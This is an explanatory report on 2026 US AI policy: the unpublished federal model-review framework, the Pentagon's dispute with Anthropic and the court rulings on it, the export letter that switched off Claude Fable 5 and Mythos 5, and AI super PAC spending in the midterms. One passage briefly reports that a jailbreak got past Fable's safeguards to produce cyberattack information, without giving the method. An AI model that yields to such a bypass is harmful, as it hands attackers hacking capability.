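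Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who had been Vance's counsel, called the result a "minor win" for the industry. He said Sacks perhaps "won the battle" by delaying the order but "lost the war", since Trump then signed practically the same document. His reading of the text seems fair. The episode shows that a few people with direct access to the president could stop an order within a day but could not make the administration give up model review while officials remained worried about Mythos.

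Reactions to the signed order did not follow party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who had fought the moratorium on state AI laws, supported it but wanted Congress to go further. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill to make reviews of advanced models mandatory under the Energy Department. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted Congress to turn the voluntary measures into law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute instead objected that the order preserved a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and could lead officials to seek control over other parts of AI development, including content.

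### The unpublished framework

The order's cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes, began under the name GOLD EAGLE. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, and *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, described its launch in late July. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse operates separately from the model review.

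The deadline for the model framework was August 1. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that agencies had completed it on time, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official would not say what the framework contained. A government list of records later supported the claim about timing, as it includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

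White House staff went through the framework with companies on August 4. The three developers that had seen the draft took part. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also names Microsoft as a participant, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) names the chip company Nvidia. Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on these meetings.

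They told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the government's 30 days with a model, officials would keep it in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Several officials would take part in the review, so no single agency would control it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

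The framework also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Section 3 of the order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and the security argument for exempting open ones is weak. A developer can withdraw access to a closed model if someone misuses it, but cannot recall copies of an open one, so a review before release would matter more for an open model with the same abilities.

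Nvidia develops open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent in the week before the briefing. The timing makes lobbying a plausible explanation, but none of these reports says that Huang asked for the exemption or that the meetings led to it. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies the framework might later cover open models.

The administration decided not to publish the framework. The order requires secrecy for the cyber test but not for the framework. The White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, but told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast" it. Defenders of the decision cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw none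 for hiding how the programme worked.

A company might not join a voluntary programme whose terms it has not seen, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported this worry among companies. Keeping the terms secret may also favour the largest developers, which saw them and commented on them. In a September 9 letter to Trump, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and strengthen those companies' position in the market. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

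Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, had already sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group wanted the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages.

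The government withheld the framework itself partly under the exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. It also cited an exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed a separate request, had argued that the framework was a final agency decision and therefore a "textbook" public record. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

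The list of withheld records includes 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it drew these partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials decide which of them get early access. The first message is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished.

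## February to July 2026: federal action against Anthropic and control over model releases

The government had already been in conflict with Anthropic for months when it began clearing trusted partners in June 2026. The conflict began with a military contract, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The Pentagon contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

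That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon held that the law and military commanders should set the limits, and that no supplier should have a veto. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

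Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

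Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury and several other agencies cut off access to Claude within days.

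The formal designation of March 3 was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

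### Two courts with opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

A 2010 statute addresses the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

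By then the government had largely abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude. Nobody disputed that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government still argued that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in public. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for this criticism violated the First Amendment, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She also noted that agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

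The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, disagreed with the ruling. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does much less to justify Hegseth's announcement that a military contractor could not use Claude even for unrelated work.

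The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It compared the risk of suspending it during an active military conflict with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

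The 2018 law covers, among other things, acts that "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority held that neither word implies bad intent, because "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. Under that reading, a company that openly enforces limits on its product can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

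The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the Constitution, since the appeals court rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA had filed a brief for Anthropic and has an interest in protecting its members' contracts, but its concern follows from the majority's definition, because software licences commonly restrict what customers may do. Three other trade groups joined that brief, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own in a personal capacity.

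On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the appeals court's decision, so the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain under the 2018 law but could not enforce the wider measures that Lin had struck down.

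### The June 12 letter

While both cases were pending, the Commerce Department took separate action against Anthropic's newest models. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, and Anthropic gave Mythos to a much smaller group.

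Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could give users information for a cyberattack. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Two people familiar with Amazon told the magazine that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11 during a call arranged to discuss something else. GeekWire reported that The Information and The Wall Street Journal also named Jassy. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in Arab News, describes him as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

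All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, but several outlets reported them separately. Amazon's motive is unclear. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, so it could have lost a lot of money if Anthropic's business suffered.

The Decoder reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the company refused. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a private notice of an export licence requirement, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

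Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison had set up a program to query Fable about once a minute, and the program lost access at 9:59 that evening (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the jailbreak was narrow because it unlocked Mythos's cyber abilities in only one case, and that it could draw similar abilities from other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt" new releases (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute,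 with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen with Fable and Mythos, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

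BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. BIS used a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict nearly all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but also finds no precedent for a worldwide rule on those grounds.

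Lawyers also questioned whether a model counts as controlled "technology". The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as a blueprint for an engine. Commerce did not identify anything that required Fable or Mythos. A Biden-era rule would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology, separately from its weights or source code.

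The weakest part of the legal case is the idea that using a model remotely is an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, without receiving the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes write a bill only to remove doubt.

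For foreigners inside the US, Commerce relied on the concept of a "deemed export". Showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can legally count as sending it to the engineer's home country. But there must be a "release" of the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access is not enough, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

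Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights. It could do this through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing this to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can sometimes do that with ordinary software, but the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export.

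Members of Congress from both parties had similar doubts. On June 18, four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

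Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It asked a judge to cancel the directive, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute. The suit was still pending on June 30, when Commerce withdrew the controls and left little for a judge to block. Whether access is an export may therefore stay unresolved until Commerce sends another such letter.

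### How Anthropic got its models back

The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5, so the public version, which had more safeguards, stayed offline while the more powerful version returned. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, since they could check a list of institutions but not millions of customers.

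Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. The promise could range from sharing test results to giving officials a say over release dates.

On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks they "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The wording suggests that Anthropic had changed its safeguards or access rules. The withdrawal ended a standoff that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put at 18 days. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

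### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos. OpenAI had already shown the government what GPT-5.6 could do. At the government's request, it first gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor describes these partners as government-approved. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and expected to widen access in the following weeks.

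No law required OpenAI to do this. Trump's June 2 order on model review was voluntary, and agencies had not yet finished the framework it called for. But the government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to switch off two models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, says the administration pressured OpenAI to restrict the release.

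In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but a company that declined the voluntary review now had to consider that Commerce might require a licence under export law.

### Punishment or security?

Some observers saw the June directive as another attempt to punish Anthropic. Trump had called the company a "radical left, woke company" in February, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Michael had both attacked it publicly. Commerce put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said the same jailbreak worked on it. Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the AI Action Plan, could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic" or "extreme national-security hawkery", and called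 it "cartoonish" either way.

The government argued that a public model with weak safeguards could give hostile states a powerful hacking tool. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Anthropic's models. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

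Kessler denied that the decision "was based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI. If Fortune's account is right, Lutnick's letter came a day after Jassy's call, so any separate assessment of the jailbreak must have been very quick, although officials had been studying Mythos since April.

The security concern was probably real. The warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and it also asked OpenAI to limit its next model. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but Fable was already public and Anthropic had reportedly refused to withdraw it. Hostility from the earlier dispute may still have made officials less patient with the company. Lin's finding of retaliation does not settle whether it did, because that finding concerned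 actions by Trump and Hegseth in February and March, not Lutnick's decision in June.

### The industry asks for written rules

Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, executives at frontier AI companies had told Politico that the administration's case-by-case control did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Many technology investors had donated to Trump's campaign because they feared Biden's AI policies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the administration's approach as shaping the industry "without ever spelling out the rules".

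The comparison with Biden is fair on predictability, because his order used a published threshold and required no approval. In June 2026 a developer could not predict which abilities would alarm officials or how to satisfy them. A company could lose a product within hours of receiving a private letter, and customers who had built the model into their own software lost it too.

Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process" in place of one-off licences. Such a process could consist of just a fixed deadline and a published test, so he was not necessarily asking for strict regulation.

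Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to Biden, said the administration lacked the experts and preparation it needed because it had earlier dismissed AI risks. He called the new system "almost vibes-based" and said it had nearly stopped new releases, a claim that describes a few weeks in June, before Fable returned. Khan had joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. A policy adviser who works with major AI laboratories said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

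## August 2025 to November 2026: AI money in the midterm elections

While AI executives negotiated with the White House, many of them and their investors were also paying to influence who would sit in the next Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the elections that ended on November 3, 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which took the figure from a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, did most of the spending. Meta's own committees concentrated on state elections.

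### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through the super PAC American Mission. Its nonprofit arm is Build American AI.

In 2025 the main super PAC reported raising $50.3 million. According to NOTUS, almost all of it came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm added $25 million in early 2026.

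The network announced much larger sums, $125 million by the end of 2025 and more than $140 million by the following spring. By July its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Build American AI may account for part of the gap, since it does not have to name its donors. Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

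Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

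Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy (WYSU, 2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million by August. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not use its money on elections, but the gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for public education frees other donations for campaigns. The nonprofit gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, and voters cannot find out whose donations funded this. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that PAC more than $2 million.

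The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertising budgets suggest. Public First wants states to keep their power to regulate AI and developers of advanced models to tell the authorities what they are doing. But Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that the group opposes state laws and pointed to its support for New York's final RAISE Act, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The networks mainly disagree about how much protection Congress should have to provide before it overrides the states.

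Meta set aside $65 million for candidates in state elections. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists the same total for two committees, American Tech Excellence ($45 million) and META California ($20 million). In June 2026 the tracker listed both as dormant and put Meta's actual spending at $1.9 million, through smaller committees in Texas and Illinois. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, counted more than $20 million in AI money for state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. That total is hard to reconcile with the tracker's figure unless Meta spent heavily over the summer or the project counted money that committees had received but not yet spent.

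### Why the advertisements rarely mention AI

In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Its advertisement mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not AI, The Texas Tribune reported. An AI-funded advertisement for the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle praised her for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs, according to ArcaMax. The Tech Oversight Project had catalogued more than 175 advertisements by August, and its researchers said most did not discuss AI.

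The networks had good reason to avoid the subject, since they could elect candidates who agreed with them about AI without persuading voters to agree too. In polls, most voters were wary of AI and did not want data centres near their homes, so praising a candidate's support for the industry could have lost votes. Even Public First, whose position was popular, could usually expect to gain more by talking about prices or health care.

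As a result, a candidate who wins with this help has no mandate from voters on AI policy, but knows who paid for the advertisements.

### The model: Fairshake

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. According to CNBC, Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. It supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents. The most prominent was Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat. Fairshake took credit for his defeat almost immediately.

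Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, and made progress on a broader crypto bill that the industry wanted. Fairshake's spending may have helped, but Republicans had also won the presidency and both chambers, so crypto companies might have gotten much of this anyway.

The attacks on opponents are meant mainly to deter other politicians. A super PAC cannot afford to fight every legislator who proposes a rule, but it can make one defeat so expensive and public that others decide not to propose one. White told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the AI super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. The threat works only if those candidates believe that the money caused the defeat and that nobody would pay to defend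 them.

This method was harder to apply to AI than to crypto, which most voters could ignore. Carson predicted early in 2026 that Leading the Future would struggle because AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on".

### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores was running for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026, would in practice decide the winner. The network pledged in November 2025 to stop him. It kept opposing him even after Governor Hochul had weakened the RAISE Act enough for the network to support it, because he had pushed for the stricter version.

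The network spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than twice as much for him.

Published totals for the race differ because they cover different groups. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two main networks, with $8 million from Leading the Future and about $13 million from Public First. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, added the $8 million to the $19 million spent by all the pro-safety super PACs, including groups outside Public First. One of the smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance, was founded by Democratic organisers and backed by technology workers, and spent $285,000. Rogelberg's title is a simplification, since Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and investors, not from OpenAI itself.

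Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came a close second. In his victory speech Lasher said he would not be "taking my cues" from either of the AI companies involved. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supported AI regulation and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Unlike Bores, he supported a moratorium on building data centres, which was a worse position for the industry.

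It is doubtful that the network caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, said that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. Calvin's side had an interest in this account of the race, but Leading the Future did not claim credit for the defeat either. In its election-night statement, it did not name Bores and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" for AI.

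The two camps disagreed afterwards about whether the campaign would frighten other candidates. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a strategic victory, because the race had shown how much money AI safety groups could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought it reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

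The threat to legislators was limited. By July 2026, Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Democrats, roughly the amount it spent against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans. Other legislators considering AI bills could see that Bores lost, but also that other donors had spent $19 million defending him. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, criticized AI super PAC money in his campaign and won a state Senate seat the same day Bores lost.

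### Safe seats, competitive seats and the $250 million

The two networks spent most of their money before the general election. Sledge counted $50.7 million spent in the primaries and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

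After the vote, many reports said that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $250 million and lost most of the races that mattered. The total comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and about $170 million of it was crypto money. In the competitive races called by November 4, the two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. About $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite Fairshake's opposition.

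The next table lists the competitive races with AI spending, using data from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It includes money spent in the primaries but excludes crypto money. White's tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as only leaning towards one party.

| Race | AI money | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million, Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
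| Michigan Senate | $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | For Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000, Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | For Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000, Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
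| North Carolina 1st district | $612,000, Guardrails Alliance | Against Buckhout, in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000, Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000, Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000, Alliance for a Better Future | For Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000, AI groups including Alliance for a Better Future | For Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |

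Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks. In its Kansas advertisement, the group openly promoted AI, which was unusual, and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit.

Leading the Future lost both of its races in the table. Public First did better, winning in Colorado and Nebraska. In Colorado, the Democrat Manny Rutinel, who campaigned for AI regulation, unseated Evans. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by a crypto billionaire but focused mainly on AI regulation, also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary.

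The AI industry's largest loss was in South Carolina, where other counts put the network's spending at $4.5 million or $4.8 million. Darline Graham had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate she said the country needed to build data centres, while many other Republicans were avoiding the issue. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name.

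The nickname let Democrats connect Graham with rising costs and Washington insiders, and the AI money made the attack more believable. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, describes an advertisement that accused data centres of "bankrolling her campaign". But Democrats also took Senate seats that year in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so Graham might have lost anyway.

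Public First's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is an overstatement, because most Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost, including one supported by Public First. Leading the Future had pointed to its record in the primaries. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that early wins had let the group expand, and its spokesman said in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

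### Democrats take Congress

Democrats won both chambers, giving them full control of Congress for the first time since 2023. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, who had held a 53-47 majority, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By November 22 they had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority there since 1992, according to AP's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026).

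The change in House control will probably affect AI law more than any single race the super PACs entered. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, had said in July that overriding state AI laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but from January 2027 his party will no longer decide which bills reach a vote. Democrats are not united against preemption. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said there was disapproval in both parties of "preempting with nothing", which leaves room for a law that overrides state laws but sets real federal standards. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes, including the frontier AI bills members have already proposed.

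### What voters think about regulating AI

In a Pew survey published in November 2025, nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, KION reported. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll found that large majorities of Republican voters supported safety tests before a model's release.

In 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules that make AI safe and protect data, even if companies then developed the technology more slowly, according to KION. Because the question mentioned a drawback, this result is better evidence of support than answers to a general question about regulation, since people often support rules in the abstract. NBC News found in March 2026 that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

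These answers do not settle the argument between the two networks, since both say they want safety rules. A May 2025 survey came closer, finding that more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach*. That result fits Public First's position better than it fits a federal law that displaces the states, though respondents may not have considered what happens when state and federal rules conflict.

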